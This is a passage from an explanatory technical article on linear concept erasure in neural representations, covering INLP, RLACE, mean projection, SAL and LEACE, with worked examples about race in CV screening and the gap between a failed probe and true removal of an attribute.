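# Why erasing a concept direction from a representation may not remove the attribute

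## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal vectors so that nobody can read a chosen attribute, such as a person's race or gender, from them. Researchers have applied these methods to language models, encoders for medical images and a foundation model for astronomy. Most of the methods use labelled examples and some linear algebra to edit a trained model without retraining it. It is harder to establish whether the attribute is gone, because "removed" can mean several things, and an edit may achieve one of them without the others.

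### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers. The list it computes at a given layer and token position (a token is a word or a piece of one) is the input's representation there, written h. If the list has 768 entries, h is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one, and the dot product h·u gives the position of h along that direction.

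Suppose a model turns each CV into a representation h and decides whom to invite to an interview. The attribute to remove, Z, is race, which divides these CVs into two groups. One direction to try is the mean difference δ, the average representation of one group minus that of the other. If h·δ tends to differ between the groups, it is a crude readout of race. A more careful readout is a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict Z from h. A linear probe computes a score w·h + c, with the weights w and constant c learned in training.

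The usual measure of how good such a score is is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. For the CVs, this is how often the probe correctly orders a random pair with one CV from each group. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and chance stays at 0.5 however rare one of the groups is.

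The simplest edit is an orthogonal projection, which deletes a vector's component along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the dot product h·u is 3 and the edited vector h′ is (0, 4). After the edit, h′·u is zero for every CV, so a probe that uses only the component along u gives every CV the same score. The edit doesn't change any component at right angles to u.

### The CV case and its channels

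Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the CV case on real CVs from information technology in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the candidates' names to signal race and gender and asked language models whether to interview each one. Instructions against bias worked in simple prompts. When the prompts also described the company or demanded a very selective choice, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

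A further experiment used anonymised CVs with one added line stating that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, or Georgetown or Emory to signal a white one. The models' decisions still differed by race.

A channel is one way in which inputs signal the attribute, together with the trace that signal leaves in the representation. The name and the college line are two channels, and dialect, for instance in the wording of a personal statement, is another. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) signalled the candidate's demographic group through names in some CVs and, in others, through an award from a national association of professionals from that group.

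Several details in a CV usually reveal the same attribute, so removing the obvious one may achieve little. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote CVs for the Singapore job market with no names, only languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models asked to guess the candidate's ethnicity reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.925 to 0.997. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, deleting the hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference to the guess, but deleting the languages as well brought the score from 0.972 down to 0.130. To guess gender, the models relied on hobbies and activities instead. Which details matter therefore depends on the attribute, and anyone editing the text or the vectors has to find out which they are.

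### Four meanings of "removed"

Somebody who reports that an edit removed race from the CV model's representations may mean any of the following:

1. The old probe fails. It predicted race before the edit, and on the edited vectors it no longer does.
2. A refitted linear probe fails. Somebody trains a new linear probe from scratch on the edited vectors, and it does no better than a constant guess.
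3. No reader of any kind succeeds. The edited vectors are statistically independent of race, so even the most elaborate classifier can only guess.
4. The model's decisions no longer depend on race.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how most of these differ with a two-coordinate example. Let the vector hold the attribute twice, h = (y, y), where y is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. In the CV model, one copy might come from the name and the other from the college. Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe can no longer distinguish the groups, but a refitted probe can predict race from the second coordinate without error.

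Whether the interview decisions still depend on race is determined by which copy the rest of the model uses. If it uses the second coordinate, its decisions depend on race exactly as before. If it uses the first, the decisions stop depending on race, but race remains perfectly readable. So when the old probe fails, new probes may still recover race and decisions may still depend on it. Even if the decisions change, race may still be readable.

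Even if a retrained linear classifier can't predict an attribute, a nonlinear one may still be able to. Suppose every CV from one group sits at 0 on a line, while half the CVs from the other group sit at −1 and half at +1. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives every CV the same score, but a classifier that uses distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. LEACE, the best-known linear erasure method, guarantees only that the group averages are equal, and only on the data used to fit it.

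Full independence is a much stronger condition, and it does carry over to decisions. If the model computes its decision from the representation alone, and the representation has the same distribution in every group, then the decision also has the same distribution in every group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* For the CV model, this means equal interview rates across groups.

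Equal rates are only one sense in which a decision can be free of race. In another sense, the model should reach the same decision when only the candidate's race changes. Such a model can still invite one group more often if the groups differ in their qualifications. Conversely, Parikh and colleagues point out that forcing different groups' representations into the same distribution can mean treating similar people from those groups differently. A report that decisions "no longer depend on race" should therefore state which sense the test measured. Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of changing only the name on a CV.

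Full independence is hard to reach in practice. Parikh and colleagues tried several training methods that aim for it, on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. With the strongest setting of the method they favoured, the best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tables and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Coming this close could also hurt performance on the task itself. On a version of the Dutch dataset where they widened the gap in outcomes between the groups, the task AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

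### Why people erase, and which meaning they need

Fairness is the most common reason to remove an attribute. Castleman and colleagues state the requirement for hiring as discriminant validity, which means that facts with no bearing on the job should not influence the choice. The employer needs decisions to change, and erasure is an indirect way to change them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *LEACE*. A model's output cannot contain more information about race than the internal vectors it is computed from. If no reader in some class can predict race better than a constant guess, a condition they call guardedness, then the model cannot use race either, provided that the class of readers is expressive enough relative to the model. This proviso matters a good deal because the layers that follow an edit in a language model are not linear.

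An intervention can also target the model's decisions directly and leave the attribute in place. Karvonen and Marks computed mean-difference directions for race and gender from a separate synthetic dataset. At every layer, they moved each vector's position along these directions to a neutral midpoint b, so that h′ = h − (h·u − b)u for each direction. The gaps in interview rates fell to below 2.5% in all cases and typically to under 1%, including gaps that came from college affiliations. They describe this as neutralising the influence of race on decisions "without necessarily erasing" the model's underlying concept of it. The result does not show that race can no longer be read from the edited vectors.

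Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, aimed to make a model rely less on an attribute while preserving its ability to recognise it. They switched off selected internal features of the language model Gemma-2-9B, then tested how unevenly it assigned professions to racial groups and how well it recognised race from names. The skew in professions fell by 34.2%, and name recognition fell by 2.1%. For gender, the skew fell by only 6.1%, and name recognition improved slightly. Some bias remained, but the results show that a model can still recognise an attribute while relying on it less.

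Privacy requires that people who obtain a representation cannot recover the attribute from it. He and colleagues describe hospitals that share embeddings, the vectors an encoder computes from medical images, instead of the images themselves. In their example, the recipient may use chest X-ray embeddings to detect a collapsed lung but should not learn whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) addresses a further risk with text, that attackers may reconstruct the original words from an embedding, including names and diseases. Because the hospital cannot control what models such people train, a failed linear probe is only limited evidence that the attribute is protected, and the hospital cannot infer protection from how its own diagnostic model behaves.

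The third use of erasure is as an experiment to test whether a model uses a property. A probe can find a property in a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore deleted properties from the vectors of the language model BERT and measured how accurately it predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Deleting that property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before the edit and 94.2% after. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word-prediction accuracy.

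*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also cautions that a model may not use a property that can be read from its representations. Demographic attributes can show this gap. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied the language model Mistral-7B as it predicted how different groups answer opinion surveys. At some points inside the model, the vectors arranged the groups roughly as real survey answers do. Yet replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

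This kind of experiment depends on the edit removing the attribute. If the attribute is still there afterwards, the experimenter cannot tell from unchanged behaviour whether the model needs it.

### The warning of 2018

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early demonstration that an attribute can seem to be gone from a representation when it is still there. They were concerned with credit, insurance and hiring decisions, such as those of a classifier that learns from CVs to favour men for managerial posts. They knew of no suitable public data, so they used tweets. They trained small neural networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, and then tested what other information the networks' vectors contained. They used dialect as a proxy for race, with tweets in African-American English standing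 for Black authors and tweets in Standard American English for white ones. They balanced the data so that a guess would be right half the time. When nothing had been done to remove race from the sentiment network's vectors, a classifier trained on them predicted it correctly in 64.5% of cases.

Elazar and Goldberg examined adversarial training as a countermeasure. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict race from the vectors, while the encoder that produces the vectors learns to do its own task and to make the adversary fail. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they called the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same data as the adversary. It reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the earlier training, an attacker reached 59.7%. In the network that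 detected mentions, race could still be predicted with 63.1% accuracy after adversarial training.

Six to thirteen points above chance is a moderate leak, well below the leak without the adversary, so the training had removed part of the signal. The adversary's score could not measure the rest because the encoder was optimized throughout training to make that particular network fail.

Elazar and Goldberg also found that attackers succeeded even on the tweets used to train the encoder. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and multiple adversaries helped in some settings. Using five adversaries lowered attackers' accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no variant eliminated the leak. The tweets for which attackers consistently identified the author's race tended to contain rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to neutralise them.

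They called an attribute "leaked" if a newly trained classifier can predict it better than chance, and "guarded" if none can. Later work on linear erasers kept the second word but narrowed it to linear readers, which makes the condition attainable and leaves more room for the attribute to survive. It can do so by several routes:

- The vector holds the attribute along more than one direction, as in (y, y), and the edit deletes only one of them.
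- The CVs signal race through another channel. An eraser fitted on names may miss the trace that a college or a dialect leaves.
- The groups match on average over everybody and still differ within a subgroup. He and colleagues found that chest tubes stayed detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.
- A nonlinear reader picks up what a linear one cannot.
- A later layer makes the attribute linearly readable again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasing a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent took a refitted probe from explaining 90% of its variation to explaining none. One attention sub-layer further on, the measure was nearly as readable as if nobody had touched it.

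Flawed tests can hide any of these or make them seem present when they are not. A linear probe fitted to the same data as the eraser may fail on that data by construction, so its failure doesn't show what would happen on new inputs. A change in a model's behaviour after an edit is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of a random edit of the same size.

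## How linear erasers are fitted and what they guarantee

To fit a linear eraser, a researcher needs a sample of inputs labelled with the attribute. For the CV model, this could be 10,000 CVs labelled with each candidate's race. The researcher runs the model on every CV, records the representation h at one layer and pairs it with the label Z. The fitting procedure uses these pairs to compute a matrix A and sometimes a constant vector b. The eraser then replaces every representation h with Ah + b, including those of new CVs that have no label.

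The main methods construct A in different ways. Some train classifiers to find the directions to delete, and others compute them from group averages.

### Finding the directions by training classifiers

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out*. For an attribute with two groups, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from h. Call its weights w.
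2. Delete every vector's component along w by orthogonal projection.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always naming the larger group.

After one round of fitting a classifier and deleting its direction, a new classifier can often still predict the attribute, so the process is repeated. Each new classifier's weights are at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds delete n directions. The output is a single projection matrix that performs all the deletions at once.

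Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. They took the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions chosen by hand from word pairs such as "man" and "woman" lowered it only to 80.7%.

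INLP deletes the direction its latest classifier used, but deleting a different one might have damaged prediction more. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets the problem up as a game. One player chooses k directions to delete so as to maximize a linear predictor's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are), while the other chooses the predictor's weights to minimize it. The user sets k, ideally to the smallest number that makes the loss as high as possible.

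For classifiers, this game has no known exact solution. Part of the difficulty is that the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so an optimiser cannot move smoothly from one candidate to another. RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) also allows these averages as candidates. It alternates between slightly improving the predictor and slightly changing the matrix to make the predictor worse. After each change to the matrix, it replaces the matrix with the nearest allowed one.

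If the predictor is a linear regression with squared error, the game has an exact solution, and deleting one direction, the covariance between h and Z, is enough. Each entry of this vector measures how strongly one coordinate of h rises and falls with Z. INLP with the same kind of regression generally starts with a different direction, so it can delete more directions than necessary.

### Computing the directions from averages

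For an attribute with two groups, the covariance points along the mean difference δ. The research group EleutherAI gives a short derivation. Let Z be 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and let p be the share of inputs with Z = 1. Then

Cov(h, Z) = p × (average of h where Z = 1 − average of h overall) = p(1 − p)δ

The last step holds because the overall average is a weighted average of the two group averages, with weights p and 1 − p. We can find this direction by computing two averages and subtracting one from the other, without a classifier.

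*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection, a single orthogonal projection that deletes the component along δ. On the GloVe gender task, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words were compared before and after erasure, mean projection had changed 8 of the 120, and the full 35 rounds of INLP had changed 43.

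INLP had also seemed to improve the word vectors, because their similarities agreed better with human judgements afterwards, with a correlation of 0.489 instead of 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions and got an average of 0.478. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. INLP's extra projections are a problem for experiments that delete a property to see whether a model needs it, since they can change the model's behaviour too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) proposes using either method instead of INLP in such experiments.

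*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to attributes with several values, using a method called spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL builds a table of the covariances between each coordinate of h and membership in each group. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to rank directions by how strongly h varies with group membership along them, and deletes the top k.

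With two groups, the two columns of this table are p(1 − p)δ and its negative, so they lie along a single direction, and deleting it gives the same edit as mean projection. With more groups, the number of directions is at most one less than the number of groups, because the deviations of the group averages from the overall average, weighted by group size, add up to zero. *LEACE* reports that erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT took 17 directions, whereas twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

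One of Shao and colleagues' own results seems to contradict the claim that two groups need only one direction. On the GloVe gender task, deleting SAL's first direction left a linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, and deleting the second as well lowered it to 50.2%. This may be because the vectors weren't centred. If the vectors have a large average that isn't subtracted, the strongest direction is roughly that average, and the difference between the groups comes second. The theory assumes centred data, so anyone using SAL should check that their vectors are centred before choosing k.

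### Why equal means and linear guardedness are the same condition

Mean projection and SAL make the group averages equal. *LEACE* proves that, for convex losses, equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to stop every linear probe from recovering the attribute, including probes that use directions quite unlike δ. Convex losses include the usual ones for training linear probes, such as the log loss of logistic regression. With a convex loss, the average penalty over several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average score (Jensen's inequality).

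Suppose the group averages are equal, and take any linear reader with score w·h + c.

1. Within each group, replace every input's score with the group's average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss stays the same or falls.
2. Because the score is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average representation.
3. The groups have the same average representation, so every input in both groups now has the same score.
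4. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the reader. As the reader was arbitrary, no linear reader beats the best constant guess.

For the converse, suppose the averages differ, so δ ≠ 0. The best constant guess under log loss gives every input the probability p of having Z = 1, which makes it a linear reader with w = 0. At this point, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is −Cov(h, Z) = −p(1 − p)δ. A small step from w = 0 in the direction of δ lowers the loss, giving a linear reader that beats the constant guess.

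A linear eraser's edit h′ = Ah + b turns the mean difference δ into Aδ, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when Aδ = 0. Mean projection meets this condition by construction, and so does SAL if it deletes every direction in its table of covariances. *LEACE* points out that both methods already had this guarantee, although no one had proved it.

The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose ten CVs from one group all sit at 0 on a line, while nine from the other sit at −1 and one at +9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns w = 0 and gives every CV the same score. But the rule "anything below −0.5 belongs to the second group" is right for 19 of the 20 CVs, and ranking the CVs by −h gives an AUROC of 0.9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its group. They proposed a version that uses a multidimensional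 median and proved a minimum number of misclassifications for it. The median is impractical to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

### LEACE and the smallest edit

The condition Aδ = 0 leaves a great deal of freedom. Setting every vector to zero would satisfy it and destroy the model. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that satisfies the condition while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

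r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2}(h − μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ is the average representation over the whole fitting sample.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
- Σ^{1/2} is the square root of Σ, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.
- Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of Σ^{1/2}. It reverses Σ^{1/2} in every direction in which the data vary and returns zero in the others.
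- P is the orthogonal projection onto the line through Σ^{+1/2}δ. With more than two groups, it projects onto the space spanned by all the mean differences after the same transformation.

The formula works from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the vector. Multiplying by Σ^{+1/2} "whitens" it, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance across the data. P picks out the part along the whitened mean difference, and Σ^{1/2} returns that part to the original scale. The eraser then subtracts this part from h.

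For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = δ·Σ⁺(h − μ) / (δ·Σ⁺δ)

and Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ. Here s(h) is a single number for each input, so the eraser can only move a vector along δ. This is why a binary attribute costs at most one direction, and none if the averages are already equal. The average of s(h) is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting s(h)δ closes the gap of δ between them.

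Mean projection has the same form, with s(h) = h·δ/(δ·δ), and here too the group averages of s(h) differ by 1. Both methods subtract a multiple of δ from each vector and differ only in the size of that multiple. LEACE uses the linear score that varies least among those whose group averages differ by 1, which keeps the edits small.

An example from *LEACE*, adapted here to CVs, shows how mean projection and LEACE differ. Let h₁ be +1 for an experienced candidate and −1 for an inexperienced one. Race, also coded as +1 or −1, is independent of experience, and the second coordinate is h₂ = experience + race. The four equally common CVs are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The mean difference between the races is (0, 2), so mean projection sets h₂ to zero. LEACE replaces h₂ with h₁, which removes race from the second coordinate but keeps experience. The average squared change is 2 for mean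 projection and 1 for LEACE.

This difference may not matter if somebody retrains the rest of the model, since experience is still available in h₁. It matters if later layers are frozen and use h₂. *LEACE* tested the effect on language models by erasing part of speech at every layer and measuring the models' loss when predicting text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

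Unlike orthogonal projections such as SAL, LEACE can make a vector longer. In early experiments on erasing at every layer, the vectors in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. The fix was to blend LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still satisfies Aδ = 0 because both matrices do.

Mean projection and LEACE preserve exactly the same information when fitted on the same data. Both subtract some multiple of δ from h, and applying LEACE to a mean-projected vector gives the same result as applying it to the original. Applying mean projection after LEACE also gives the same result as mean projection alone, up to a constant shift. A reader that can learn any linear map as its first step can therefore recover the same amount after either method. If the attribute remains in some other direction after one method, switching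 to the other won't remove it.

### Two variants, with labels at run time and with a task to protect

If the researcher knows Z for every input to be edited, an even smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE uses the label itself to decide how far to move each vector:

r(h, Z) = h − (Z − p)δ

When the groups are equal in size, the method shifts every vector in one group by half of δ and every vector in the other by half of δ in the opposite direction, which moves both group averages to their midpoint. For any type of attribute, it predicts h from Z by ordinary linear regression, keeps the residual, and adds a constant to preserve the overall average.

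This edit can make the attribute easier to read. Suppose h is a single number, either 0 or 1, and is 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If the groups are equal in size, guessing the group from h is right 60% of the time. Here δ is 0.2, so the edit subtracts 0.1 from the first group and adds 0.1 to the second. The first group now has the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the second has 0.1 and 1.1. The averages are now equal, but anyone who looks at the exact value can identify the group every time.

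EleutherAI observed this in preliminary experiments. Neural networks trained from scratch on vectors edited with Oracle LEACE often predicted the attribute better than networks trained on the original vectors. EleutherAI therefore advises against training networks on the edited vectors and suggests using Oracle LEACE with frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces it leaves. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the attribute in this way because it applies the same function to every vector, regardless of its label.

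The other variant preserves information needed for a prediction task. Suppose an employer wants to predict a candidate's qualification, Y, and qualification is correlated with race in the fitting sample. Removing race with LEACE may then also weaken the link between h and Y. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* with a method called SPLINCE ("Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation"), which they first posted as SPLICE.

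SPLINCE equalises the group averages and leaves the covariance between h and Y unchanged. For a binary attribute and a binary task, it again subtracts s(h)δ, with a gap of 1 between the groups' average scores, but s(h) must now also have zero covariance with Y, so that subtracting s(h)δ doesn't change how h varies with Y. Among the scores that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that varies least. Both conditions can be met only if the average difference between qualified and unqualified candidates doesn't lie along δ. The extra condition usually makes the edit larger than LEACE's.

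Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier erasers on benchmarks that include Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They also prove that SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL all lead to the same predictions if the final linear classifier is refitted on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because all three delete the same directions, and the new classifier can compensate for every other difference. SPLINCE can therefore help when the classifier is frozen or retrained with regularisation.

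### The limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear one may still recover the attribute from the edited vectors. After mean projection on the GloVe word vectors, for instance, a small neural network still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy.

The guarantee also holds only at the edited layer. The edit changes the inputs to later layers, and so changes the averages and covariances of their representations. Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model will therefore mostly be based on outdated statistics when they are all applied together. *LEACE* avoids this by fitting them in order, in a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the end of the model.

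Even a linear classifier at the edited layer may still treat the groups differently in some respects. Equal averages mean that any linear score has the same average in both groups, but they don't guarantee that a classifier is right equally often for members of each group who have the same profession. On Bias in Bios, *LEACE* measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their actual profession, combined across professions. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised it again to 0.158. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that gender could be hidden over a whole dataset and still be readable among nurses alone.

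Finally, the averages and covariances in the formula belong to a particular distribution of inputs. The researcher estimates them from a finite sample, so even on new inputs of the same kind the averages will be only approximately equal. *Null It Out* states the assumption that the fitting data are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the data on which the eraser will be used, and notes that this is hard to achieve.

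The distribution on which the eraser is fitted includes how the inputs signal the attribute. If every CV in the fitting sample signals race through the candidate's name, then δ is the mean difference that names produce in the representation. CVs that signal race through a college have their own mean difference, which may point in another direction. Because the eraser can only subtract multiples of δ, it removes the college difference completely only if the two differences lie along the same line, and nothing in the theorem implies that they do.

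## Why deleting a probe's direction leaves the attribute readable

The simplest way to try to remove an attribute is to train one linear probe and project out the direction of its weights. For the CV model, this means training a probe to predict race and deleting its direction from every vector. That probe then fails, but a new one trained on the edited vectors often does nearly as well as the first did, so INLP repeats the step. Linear guardedness requires removing the mean difference δ, but a probe's weights usually point in another direction, so deleting that direction leaves part of δ in the vectors.

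### Where a probe's weights point

A direction separates two groups well if the gap between their averages is large compared with the spread inside each group. Along a direction w, the gap is w·δ and the variance inside a group is w·Σ_w w. Here Σ_w is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together among members of the same group. If Σ_w is the same for both groups, the direction with the largest gap relative to the spread is

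w = Σ_w⁻¹δ

Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which members of the same group differ a lot, and more to directions in which they hardly differ. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (Owen and Roediger, 2014) notes that logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly this direction if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

Suppose δ = (1, 3), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, with variances 1 and 9. Each coordinate's gap equals its standard deviation, so both are equally informative. The probe's direction is Σ_w⁻¹δ = (1, 1/3), so its score is proportional to 3h₁ + h₂. For normally distributed groups, the AUROC of a score is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

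| Deleted direction | Best remaining score | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3h₁ + h₂ | 6 | 4.24 | 0.84 |
| The probe's, (3, 1) | 3h₂ − h₁ | 8 | 9.06 | 0.73 |
| The mean difference, (1, 3) | 3h₁ − h₂ | 0 | 4.24 | 0.50 |

Deleting the probe's direction turns δ into (−0.8, 2.4), which is still 80% of its original length. A refitted probe uses what is left.

The same thing happens with other distributions. Owen and Roediger prove that the weights of a logistic regression make an angle of less than 90° with the mean difference δ, as long as the groups overlap and no coordinate is redundant. Deleting the direction of the weights therefore shortens δ, but removes it completely only if the weights lie along δ. A refitted logistic regression will pick up whatever remains of δ.

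How readable the attribute remains depends on how much the variance differs between directions. If all directions have the same variance, the probe's weights lie along δ and the deletion works. With δ = (0.2, 20) and variances of 1 and 100, the probe gives both coordinates equal weight, although nearly all of the difference is in the second. Deleting the probe's direction then lowers the AUROC only from 0.922 to 0.918.

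Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of equal size even though one contains no brain signal. If we delete the direction of those weights, the sum of the two readings remains and still contains the signal. If we instead delete the first sensor's reading, only the heartbeat is left.

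Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They point out that LEACE uses both when it subtracts s(h)δ, since the filter determines s(h) and δ is the pattern for a two-group attribute. The probe's direction is therefore useful for deciding how far to move a vector, but the vector should be moved along δ.

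Fel and colleagues also compared the two directions in an experiment on bird photographs. In the training images, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so a classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. They trained classifiers on a frozen encoder's representations, with a penalty for relying on a chosen background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalising the direction Σ_w⁻¹δ gave about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as they penalised directions with more variance, then levelled off in a range that includes δ. The experiment tested what the classifiers relied on rather than what a probe could read, but the same explanation probably applies, since a classifier penalised for using a direction with little variance can still rely on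 other directions.

Deletion can leave even more of the attribute readable when the direction is poorly estimated. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that deleting one direction estimated from a sample of 250 removed essentially no decodable information from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The paper attributes this to the sample being too small for that family of models.

### A puzzle in GPT-2

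Someone who expects a probe to find the only direction for a concept may find the results of an informal experiment on GPT-2 confusing. The experimenter collected sentences about men and women and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them using GPT-2's vectors from halfway through its 48 layers. The classifier labeled 95% of the sentences correctly. After the experimenter projected out the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the text that GPT-2 wrote hardly changed.

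RLACE, which trains the projection and the classifier against each other, also deleted a single direction, but accuracy fell to about 50%. After the deletion, GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. RLACE's direction and the probe's had a cosine similarity of 0.6. The experimenter found the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics, and in a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M.

The classifier's direction separated the groups cleanly, while RLACE's direction had the larger difference between them. The experimenter first reported the reverse, having swapped the titles of two plots. The corrected result is what one would expect if the classifier finds something like Σ_w⁻¹δ and RLACE something closer to δ. The evidence about GPT-2's behaviour is much weaker than the evidence about readability, because it came from a handful of prompts with three completions each.

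In a later edit, the experimenter credited Haghighatkhah and colleagues with a satisfying explanation, based on how the support vector machine, the classifier that INLP often uses, chooses its direction. It puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the groups, so only the points at the edges of the groups determine its direction. Two datasets can have the same edges, and so the same classifier, while the points inside are distributed very differently. Deleting the classifier's direction may therefore work well on one dataset and badly on the other. The deletion guarantees only that no linear classifier can still separate the groups perfectly.

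Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, replied that the result had surprised him and his coauthors too. RLACE had started as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. For some aims, the best directions to delete are the ones that capture the most. For example, deleting the directions with the most variance reduces variance the most. Ravfogel and his coauthors found that this principle does not carry over to classification.

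### Refitting the probe

Jiang's example of a vector that holds the attribute twice, h = (y, y), is an extreme case. There is no spread within the groups, so Σ_w has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights separate the groups perfectly. A probe may therefore use only one copy. Deleting the mean difference, (1, 1), sets both coordinates to zero, so a one-direction edit can remove both copies if the direction covers both. The example with δ = (1, 3) is a noisy version of the same case, with the second copy and its noise both three times as large.

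Jiang tested the deletion on small networks trained to keep track of a changing state. There were three tasks:

- Parity: after each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- S3: apply a sequence of rearrangements to three objects and name the resulting order, out of six possible ones.
- Dyck-2: after each symbol in a string of two types of bracket, give the number of brackets still open, up to ten.

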